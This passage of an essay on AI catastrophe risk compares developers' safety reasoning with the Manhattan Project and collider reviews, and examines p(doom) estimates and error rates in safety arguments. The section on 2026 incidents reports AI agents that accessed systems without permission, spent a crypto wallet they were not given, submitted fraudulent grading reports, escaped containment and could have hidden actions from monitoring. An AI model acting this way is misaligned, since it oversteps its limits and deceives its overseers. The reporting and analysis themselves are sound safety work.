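No single decision would bring this about. A bank might replace its analysts and a ministry might let AI draft its rules, each for sensible reasons. A developer could run every test it has, find that its model does exactly what users ask, and still contribute to the problem by releasing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. The collider reviews had no similar problem, because if the collisions were harmless, running the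 machine for another ten years would not slowly take power away from anybody.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a related idea, *accumulative existential risk*, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until some event triggers a catastrophe. The trigger might be modest, such as a cyberattack that a healthier society would have survived. On this view, an incident that does little damage this year could do far more in ten years, so nobody can judge its danger by looking only at the AI system involved.

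One objection is that people have feared for their jobs since the first factories, and new kinds of work have always appeared. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite electrification and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the thinking to people, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. If they are right, the past record is weak evidence about AI. Watching wages may not give much warning either, because in a simplified model they present, wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

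*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, assumes that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This seems to be a weakness. A country with mass unemployment and failing institutions might be unable to keep building data centres, and angry voters might stop construction while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate, because the pressures on the economy, culture and government reinforce one another. But their argument requires coordination to keep failing for years, in many countries, even though people could see the effects.

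It is also hard to see how people in general lose control if every AI system obeys its owner. Some owners might become far too powerful, but they would still be human. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any owner who insisted on keeping people in charge would lose out to competitors, so owners would hand over more and more decisions. That is plausible for companies in a fierce market but less convincing for governments, which can tax the winners or forbid some uses of AI. Gradual disempowerment looks like a serious possibility that depends heavily on what governments do, and no one can learn much about that from a developer's safety tests.

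### The incidents of 2026

More abrupt failures have happened, though so far on a small scale. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, although its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. A third, used to grade other models, tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

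The best-known incident came to light in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced when the models escaped their test environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

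A breach in Australia shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information, but the prime minister still complained about the delay in disclosure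 (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the two-week pause the company's first in response to safety concerns.

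The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt training on 25 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its strengthened test environments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training without internet access on 1 October. OpenAI told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again.

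The 19 cases don't give a failure rate, because they are only the ones that OpenAI found and chose to publish. Reuters reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of the 19 was a permanent loss of control, so each counts as a success in the half-life formula. That standard is so lenient that a developer who saw only the formula's failures would learn nothing until it had permanently lost control, which is why smaller failures are worth publishing.

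Several of the incidents also involved models in training or internal testing, before any public release.

### Whether small failures teach enough

OpenAI's version of learning by trial and error is *iterative deployment*. A company releases AI in stages and uses what it learns from each one to make the next safer, instead of building a very powerful system in private and releasing it all at once. OpenAI (2025) named iterative deployment as a foundation of its Preparedness Framework.

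The events of 2026 lend this some support. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain strength use tools, and it estimated that this would use roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also responded faster, taking up to eight weeks to record the Medicare breach but days at most to halt training after the September escape. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. Warnings alone would probably not have led to these changes so quickly.

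The lessons did not prevent the next failure. In August, OpenAI described new controls meant to stop a single compromise from giving a model unauthorised internet access. About a month later, a research model got such access through a configuration error. Reuters reported that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

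Developers also have to learn from a failure before they take the next step. The OpenAI model that spent someone else's cryptocurrency did so on 26 June, but the company did not find out until September. By then it had built the model's successor, Astra, and had concluded in early August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. An unnoticed failure can also make the next model worse. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's automated graders rewarded cheating that they failed to detect, which would have made the model more likely to cheat again.

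Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to trial and error applies here too. Engels and colleagues likewise write that "we may only get one chance" to control the first superhuman systems. After the failures of 2026, OpenAI could still search its records, read what the models had written while they worked, and halt their training. With a much stronger model, people might not be able to do any of this.

Taking smaller steps helps only when the danger of each step shrinks faster than its size. Suppose a developer replaces one large increase in capability, which has a 10% chance of disaster, with ten small ones that have a 1% chance each. The total risk is still about 9.6%. It would fall further if, for instance, people could supervise a slightly stronger system far more reliably than a much stronger one.

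In the model that Engels and colleagues built, supervising a strong system through a chain of intermediate ones can help or hurt. In some cases, the chain raised the estimated chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. But where the supervised system had the advantage even over an equally capable supervisor, the chain lowered the chance of success, and a single step was best. Nobody knows which case describes real frontier models. Their model also leaves out what people might learn between steps, which is the main benefit that supporters of iterative deployment claim.

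Gradual disempowerment would be a difficult case for iterative deployment for a different reason. There might be plenty of time to respond, but if a company replaced its staff with reliable AI, the company and its customers would see a success, so nobody would file an incident report.

Developers can measure how quickly they detect more abrupt failures. If a company needs three months to discover what its last model did wrong, but starts training a stronger one after two, it increases the danger before it has learned from those failures. OpenAI seems to have been in roughly that position in the summer of 2026. Its faster response in September suggests that companies can shorten the delay, at least for failures their monitoring can detect.

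## Compton's three in a million and the probabilities AI leaders state

Compton's three in a million is the only limit that anyone on the Manhattan Project is known to have set on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Critics now cite it when they criticize AI developers, some of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The number comes from a single magazine article, and later writers have changed both its size and its meaning.

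### Buck's report and Bethe's denial

The novelist Pearl Buck wrote the article for *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after Trinity, based on a conversation with Compton. In the passage AI Impacts quotes, Compton told her he would not have gone on with the project if the chance of the explosion vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", Buck wrote, and the work continued.

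Her account therefore contains two numbers, a limit and a calculated chance just below it. The second is hard to believe. The safety factor in the 1946 ignition paper is not a probability, and nobody has produced a wartime calculation that gives one. It would also be quite a coincidence for the result to fall just under the limit Compton had in mind.

Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the story in 1976. He wrote that there had never been any such probability, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He and Compton may have meant different things by "probability". If the physics forbids ignition, no number of bombs will ignite the air. But physicists can still slightly doubt that they got the physics right, and three in a million could describe that doubt. Bethe's denial doesn't rule out this reading, though he would probably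 have known if anyone had calculated a figure.

Compton lived for three years after the article appeared, was still lecturing in the month before he died, and never disputed it. AI Impacts concludes that he probably did have that limit. His silence is weak evidence, since few people bother to correct a magazine. His earlier memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no such number. In it he recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that nobody should make the bomb unless the calculations firmly showed that it could not explode the air or the sea. He may have used three in a million to explain to a novelist what he meant by "could not".

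Later accounts misquote the figure. Engels and colleagues, who call the story "apocryphal", put it at 3 in 100,000, which is ten times too high. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), which reports on their paper, gives one in three million, about nine times too low. The two versions differ by a factor of 90. In both, Compton learns that the chance is tiny and supports the test, but both leave out the limit he set. That omission matters more than the wrong numbers, because scientists say that a risk is small much more often than they say what level of risk would make them stop.

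About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives 6,900 expected deaths, which AI Impacts rounds to about 7,000. (The misquoted versions would give 69,000 and about 770.) AI Impacts notes that the chance is of the same order as that of dying in one skydiving jump, and by that comparison Compton's limit can look cautious. But AI Impacts also cites estimates that between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future. If they count too, the expected loss is at least 30 million lives, and the limit can look reckless.

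### What AI leaders have said

People in AI call their estimates *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe affecting all of humanity. The best-known figures often refer to different events, even though they look alike.

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. That December he told BBC Radio 4 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years, NDTV reported. He had earlier said 10%. In a later interview he gave the same 10% to 20% for the chance that AI systems would "take over", and he named no period (Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). An AI takeover need not kill everyone. Hinton has also said that he personally puts the danger above 50%, and that he arrives at 10% to 20% after allowing for the people who think it is lower. His personal estimate may be why Engels and colleagues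 list him among those who expect a loss of control by default, which his usual figure would not suggest.

IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* reported that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20% at a conference in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, reported that he gave the same range in Riyadh that October for the chance that AI "goes bad". By 2026 other people were stating the figure for him. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* reported that July that he "maintains" it. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of an interview with *The Economist*, the interviewer reminds him of the figure and he replies, "It's not zero." When she asks whether he still holds to 10% to 20%, he talks about the heat death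 of the universe.

Asked for his p(doom) on stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go really, really well at 75% (Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025)). He gave no time span. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so he can't have meant them very precisely.

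Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has given no figure. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10% and asked for Pichai's. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai answered that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because if the danger were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to reduce it. (The version of this remark in the transcript's opening highlights has a few extra words that make him seem to deny that the risk is high.) The argument has some force, since a frightening forecast can lead people to prevent what it describes, but it works only if people see the danger in time and agree about it.

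Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made the most specific statement of the five, and it concerns the worst outcome. Alignment science is research meant to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026, responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger wrote that AI could "kill all humans" and that he thought the chance was over 10% within the next decade. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) also reports that he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it.

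Time spans change the comparison more than one might expect. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Hinton's 10% to 20% over 30 years is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. Hubinger's "over 10%" is therefore the more alarming figure, although it sounds like the bottom of Hinton's range. (Neither of them is likely to think the risk is spread evenly.)

### Dividing by Compton's threshold

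| Who and when | Stated chance | Event | Time span | Multiple of three in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | 33,000–67,000 |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None given | 33,000–67,000 |
| Pichai, June 2025 | None | | | |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 83,000 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 33,000 |

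The multiples in the last column compare two different kinds of number. Compton's was the most risk he would tolerate, while Hubinger's is the risk he expects. It is reasonable to compare an expected risk with a limit. If Hubinger is right, and if Compton's limit applies to AI, then the risk from AI development as a whole is more than 33,000 times that limit. This doesn't mean Hubinger is 33,000 times as tolerant of risk as Compton was, because someone could believe the 10%, want every company to stop, and still work for one of them in the hope of reducing the risk.

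Only Hubinger's and Hinton's extinction figures concern the same outcome as Compton's. Amodei's 25% might include a future in which most people survive under a dictatorship, and someone could reasonably accept a higher chance of that than of extinction.

The estimates also differ in scope, since Compton was considering one bomb project and Hubinger's 10% covers everything that every AI developer might do in ten years. A company deciding whether to release a model next month can't take 10% as the risk of that decision, and Hubinger called the risk from present models low. The company could ask how much the release adds to the 10%, but none of the figures in the table helps answer that.

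AI estimates are also hard to compare with the collider limits because they are different kinds of number. Dar and colleagues put the risk from strangelets over ten years of RHIC at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸, and Hubinger's 10% is five million times that. But their figure was a ceiling, calculated from how often stars explode, and they thought the real chance far smaller. Hubinger's is a *credence*, a degree of personal belief, and nobody can retrace the reasoning behind it. If Dar and colleagues had also stated a credence, the ratio would probably be much larger than five million. A comparison of ceilings isn't possible, because no calculation has yet set an upper limit below 100% on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

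### Tegmark's proposal that companies calculate the risk

Max Tegmark wants to replace such guesses with calculations. He co-wrote the 2025 paper by Engels and colleagues that named the *Compton constant* and defined it as the probability that people fail to keep control of a superintelligent AI. He told The Guardian that the companies building superintelligence should calculate this probability before they release such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said. He thought that if several companies arrived at a shared figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

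The proposal would improve on p(doom) in at least one respect, because a company would have to say which event it meant and show its assumptions. Outsiders could then challenge the weakest assumption, which is hard to do when an executive gives only a percentage on stage.

But the name "constant" is misleading, because the chance of losing control depends on how a particular system works and who is supervising it. Each company would need a separate figure for each system, and would have to recalculate it whenever the system or its supervision changed. A company that wanted to go ahead could also look for assumptions that made the probability acceptably low. Even with a calculated probability, someone still has to choose the highest acceptable risk, preferably before seeing the result. Retellings of Compton's story left out this choice of a limit.

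Tegmark told The Guardian that he had done calculations like Compton's, and he put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's survival at 90%. The obvious basis for the 90% figure is his paper, in which supervision of a much stronger system succeeded in an estimated 9.4% to 51.7% of cases, depending on the game. The implied failure rates are 48.3% to 90.6%, and they are above 86% in three of the four games.

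However, the games don't establish the 90%. The researchers had told the models to misbehave, so the results show only how often supervision might fail if an AI tried to defeat it. The chance of losing control is that failure rate multiplied by the chance that a real system would try. If the chance of trying were one half, a failure rate of 90% would become 45%. Someone who thinks that superintelligent systems will almost certainly have goals of their own can keep the 90%, but the figure then depends largely on a belief that the games did not test.

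The success rate also depends on how much stronger the supervised system is. The researchers reported results for one gap in ability. A smaller gap would have given a higher rate, and nobody knows how large the gap will be between people and the first superintelligent AI. Engels and colleagues were more careful in the paper than Tegmark was with The Guardian. They called their work a first small step and said that experts did not agree on the probability. So the 90% is Tegmark's credence, as the 10% is Hubinger's, although Tegmark has at least published work that others can dispute.

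### Limits from reactors, asteroids and radiation

If Compton's number is too poorly documented to serve as a standard, a limit could be based on risks that society already regulates or lives with. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed deriving a tolerable risk of extinction from nuclear safety standards and the danger from asteroids. Whether this works depends largely on the units.

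American rules, which Engels and colleagues cite, call for a reactor's chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. Extinction is far worse than a damaged core, so the limit for it should be far lower. Suppose a bad reactor accident kills 1,000 people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, or 8 million times as many. Dividing one in 10,000 by 8 million gives a limit of about 10⁻¹¹ per year.

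An asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, so people already live with a natural risk of about 10⁻⁸ a year. A limit set at that level would be 800 times the one derived from reactors.

Part of the gap arises because the reactor standard applies to each reactor, and the world has about 400. If all of AI development corresponds to all the world's reactors together, the limit rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ a year, close to the asteroid figure. If each AI company corresponds to one reactor, the limit stays at 10⁻¹¹. The agreement with the asteroid figure is partly luck, because it depends on the assumption of 1,000 deaths. Most accidents that damage a core kill far fewer people, and a smaller number would make the limit stricter.

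Both limits are annual rates, but most of the AI figures are not. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, over which an asteroid-sized risk of 10⁻⁸ per year adds up to 10⁻⁷, so his figure is one million times larger. Dividing it by the annual rate gives ten million, which is ten times too high. Compton's threshold was a total for the whole project, equal to 300 years of asteroid risk.

The asteroid standard is also open to the moral objection that a company isn't entitled to add a hazard just because a natural one of the same size already exists. People live with asteroids because until recently they had no choice, and they now pay astronomers to look for dangerous ones. Still, a limit much stricter than the asteroid standard would forbid risks far smaller than those everyone already faces.

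According to AI Impacts, Kent started from the radiation risks that regulators tolerate and proposed limiting the risk of killing everyone to 10⁻¹⁵ a year, ten million times below the asteroid rate. With a population of 10 billion, that is one expected death every 100,000 years. When he included future generations, assuming a steady population until the Sun destroys the Earth, the limit fell to 10⁻²². The Brookhaven physicists called their calculated limits "a comfortable margin of error" in a first version of their report, but in the end they named no acceptable risk.

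Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, would allow far more than any of these. In 2023 he used the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of catastrophe he would accept from AI, and wrote that his "might be as high as" 2% if people learned the answers to humanity's greatest questions in return. AI Impacts calculates that a 2% chance means 160 million expected deaths, about four times the population of Canada. Aaronson's limit is more than 6,000 times Compton's, but well below the probabilities that Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger give. It is also below the 5% to 10% that the median researcher gave in a survey AI Impacts cites, so someone who accepted both Aaronson's limit and the survey's estimate would have to oppose going ahead.

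### Lives that AI might save

Aaronson was willing to accept a higher risk because he expected something in return. Compton also had a benefit in mind, since the United States believed it was racing Germany to build the bomb, but he told Buck it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Supporters of AI often expect much more from it than a military advantage. Musk said in the interview with *The Economist* that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

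Musk's version of the argument is weak, because the most likely outcome doesn't decide whether a gamble is worth taking. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers most likely won't fire. A better version compares expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If a superintelligent AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.75% chance of extinction. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

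By this reckoning, Compton's limit is far too strict. Three in a million of today's population is about 24,000 people, roughly the number who die every three and a half hours. Aaronson's 2% corresponds to a little under three years of deaths, and Hubinger's 10% to about thirteen years.

The calculation depends on several generous assumptions. It assumes that AI would prevent nearly every death almost at once, although drugs need trials and hospitals take time to build. It also assumes that only the most dangerous form of AI could do this, but a less powerful system that could find new medicines would provide many of the benefits without a delay. Finally, it counts only people alive now. If the 10¹³ future people of the lowest estimate count equally, saving 60 million lives justifies a risk of only six in a million, about twice Compton's figure.

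Consent is also a problem. A patient with a fatal disease may sensibly choose an operation that kills one person in ten. Most of the world's 8 billion people are not about to die, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. Dying people haven't agreed to a delay either, so the lack of consent doesn't refute the argument, but a company still can't settle the matter by weighing the lives on everyone's behalf.

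Fridman put a different argument to Pichai, who agreed with it. People can destroy themselves without AI, and AI might help prevent that, so one should compare p(doom) with AI to p(doom) without it. If humanity faced a 10% chance of catastrophe from other causes and AI halved it, AI could add a risk of up to about 5% and still leave people safer overall. The reasoning is correct, but the 10% and the halving are as hard to estimate as p(doom) itself. AI may also make some of the other dangers worse, for instance by helping someone design a virus. And a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while Hubinger was talking about an event that leaves none.

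### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many people think these estimates carry almost no information. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It quotes Hinton saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is small, also considers every figure a wild guess. Fortune (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind said the odds are not zero but was wary of giving a percentage.

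The agreement around 10% to 20% is weaker evidence than it looks, because three people who repeat a number to one another are closer to one source than to three. When Musk gave his figure in 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton later said he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk. Hinton had reached his own figure partly by averaging in the opinions of people he knew.

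People also can't check these forecasts against a track record, as they can a weather forecaster's. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, people have a reason to trust the next forecast. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to compare it with the forecasts. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". It also reports the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their value and attract favourable regulation, but says it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models.

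Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. That is probably true of many of these statements, but it is hardly reassuring. If Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, to use Axios' example, passengers would not feel better on learning that the number only expressed uncertainty.

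Compton's threshold is still useful, however shaky its origins, because a person can't honestly say a risk is below three in a million without strong positive grounds for thinking the disaster can't happen. Having no idea how likely it is doesn't count as such a ground. Hinton thinks nearly all experts would agree that the chance of an AI takeover is more than 1% and less than 99%. That range is very vague, but even its lower end is over 3,000 times Compton's limit. People who consider the danger remote also need positive grounds to put it below that limit. LeCun has called an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which would be compatible with a risk of one in a thousand.

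The vagueness also matters less for some decisions than for others. A true figure of 10% or 25% would be too high under Compton's limit, or even Aaronson's 2%, so the difference between them wouldn't change the decision. A disagreement between 1% and 10% would change it under Aaronson's limit. AI Impacts quotes two researchers, self-described AI optimists, who put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. At that level of risk, the work could continue under Aaronson's limit but not under Compton's.

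## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

Even a carefully calculated probability leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed how much this can matter for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, using the LHC as its main example. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a hidden flaw, the true chance could be much higher, and far more than one argument in a billion has a hidden flaw.

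### Two risks added together

The overall chance is the sum of two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Ord and colleagues worked through the case in the middle column below. The last column applies the same formula to an imaginary AI safety case, with a more modest claim and more doubt about the argument.

| | Report claiming one in a billion | AI safety case claiming one in a million |
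|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Chance of disaster if it is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Risk if sound × chance sound | About 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| Risk if flawed × chance flawed | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Total | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |

In both cases the total is about a thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a smaller claim would hardly help. If the AI developer lowered its claim from one in a million to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a thousand. To reach Compton's three in a million, the developer would have to cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to about one in 5,000, or find good reasons to think a flaw would be much less dangerous.

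A claim of impossibility has the same weakness. Bethe called atmospheric ignition "simply impossible", which puts the risk at zero if his argument is right but doesn't change the risk if it is wrong.

The correction matters much less when the claimed risk is large. Adding one in 100,000 would barely change an estimate of 10%. Ord and colleagues argue that doubt should raise a very low estimate, even though a mistake can exaggerate a danger as easily as hide it. There is almost no room below one in a billion, so practically any other value is higher.

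### How often careful work is wrong

Ord and colleagues used error rates in science to estimate the chance of a flaw. They cited Cokol and colleagues, who found that journals had retracted about six in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues considered their own estimate of one in 1,000 rather optimistic.

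"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where an argument can fail: the calculation, the model of the situation, and the theory behind the model. Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Failures of theory are rarer but can last for decades. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Computer-checked proofs can now exclude most calculation errors, but they can't show that the model or the theory is right.

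Multiplying these error rates by the high chance of disaster given a fatal flaw exaggerates the risk. Most of the errors in the 11% were slips in rounding or copying, which usually don't change a paper's conclusion. If flaws include such slips, disaster remains very unlikely when an argument is flawed. An estimate that uses the chance of disaster given a fatal flaw needs the lower rate of flaws that would overturn the conclusion.

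### What the formula implied for the colliders

Dar and colleagues' limit on the strangelet risk at RHIC, two in a billion per year, took about 30 steps to derive. Ord and colleagues pointed out that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The possibility of error would then add no more than another two in a billion only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, were below about one in 1.5 million. It may well be that low, because a dangerous strangelet requires several unlikely conditions at once. But then the reassurance comes mainly from the theory of strange matter, and much less from the calculation about exploding stars.

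One collider argument was flawed. When RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observation selection undermined the Brookhaven committee's limit on the probability of vacuum decay. Their corrected limit was one in a trillion per year, more than 10²⁴ times weaker than the committee's limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over ten years, although the machine was no more dangerous than before. The new limit was still low enough for RHIC to keep running.

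For the LHC, Ord and colleagues started from the number of expected deaths that people might accept. Destroying the Earth would have killed about 6.5 billion people, so to stay within a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in ten million. They supposed, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word and called for further analysis by a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics. They expected CERN to go ahead without this analysis, and it did.

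The 0.15% is the weakest point in their case. Their opening example used 0.1% for the same quantity, which would have put the LHC within the limit, at 650 expected deaths. Physicists also had grounds for a much lower value, because a dangerous black hole would have to meet several unlikely conditions at once, and a mistake in the safety report would not make any of them true.

Some physicists have been too confident in their safety arguments. Mangano, who helped develop the argument from white dwarfs, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. That may be the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, but nobody should be that confident, because the argument could be flawed. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the total would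 be 10⁻²⁴, far above 10⁻⁴⁰.

### How CERN changed its black-hole argument

CERN's 2003 safety panel relied on the theory that black holes evaporate. But in 2001, two theorists had suggested using particle accelerators to test that theory. Relying on a theory for safety is awkward when the same machine might be the first to test it, and critics asked how CERN could assume the theory was right.

By 2008 the safety argument no longer depended only on black holes evaporating. According to Ord and colleagues, Giddings and Mangano added two arguments in case black holes proved stable. The first was that stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would already have trapped some. The second was that dense stars have survived. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

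The argument from charge is well chosen because it gets stronger if physicists are wrong about evaporation, which is when it is needed. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process closely related to the one that makes it evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about one, they are probably wrong about the other.

The episode shows that a panel of good physicists could publish a safety argument that depended on one untested process, and that it took five years and some persistent critics to produce a better one. The original argument was not found to be wrong, however. Physicists still expect black holes to evaporate, and the 2008 review confirmed the earlier reasoning.

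### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954. The designers expected 6 megatons, according to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), or 4 to 8, according to Ord and colleagues. The bomb yielded 15. It contained two forms of lithium, and the designers thought that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But lithium-7 also turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and this nearly tripled the yield. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious doses of radiation, and a Japanese fisherman died.

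Nielsen is glad that physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. Both calculations came from the same laboratory, but the lithium error doesn't imply that the world was lucky in 1945, because the two calculations used different kinds of assumptions. The Castle Bravo designers wanted a realistic forecast, and they set the contribution of lithium-7 to zero, the lowest value it could have. In the ignition paper, the physicists had already assumed the worst about nitrogen, so it could not have surprised them as lithium-7 did.

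Another part of the calculation could still have been wrong. The Castle Bravo forecast was off by a factor of 2.5, more than the ignition paper's worst-case safety factor of 1.6. An error of that size in the heat-loss estimate would have eliminated the margin, and the case for safety would have depended on the enormous amount of air a bomb would have to heat. Ord and colleagues conclude that conservative assumptions are not enough when the stakes are this high, and that an estimate must also hold up despite mistakes in its theory, model and arithmetic.

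We can't estimate an error rate from Castle Bravo, because people remember it for going wrong. Nielsen uses it as an example of dangers that exist in nature before anyone suspects them. He groups it with asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and he fears that superintelligent AI would discover such dangers much faster than institutions can respond. He thinks it very likely that some would be cheap and simple enough to threaten civilisation, though he acknowledges that people with other kinds of expertise often find this implausible. If he is right, a safety case faces a problem that better testing of the model won't solve, because a model could follow its instructions perfectly and still give its users something dangerous that nobody had thought to forbid.

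### What AI companies have published

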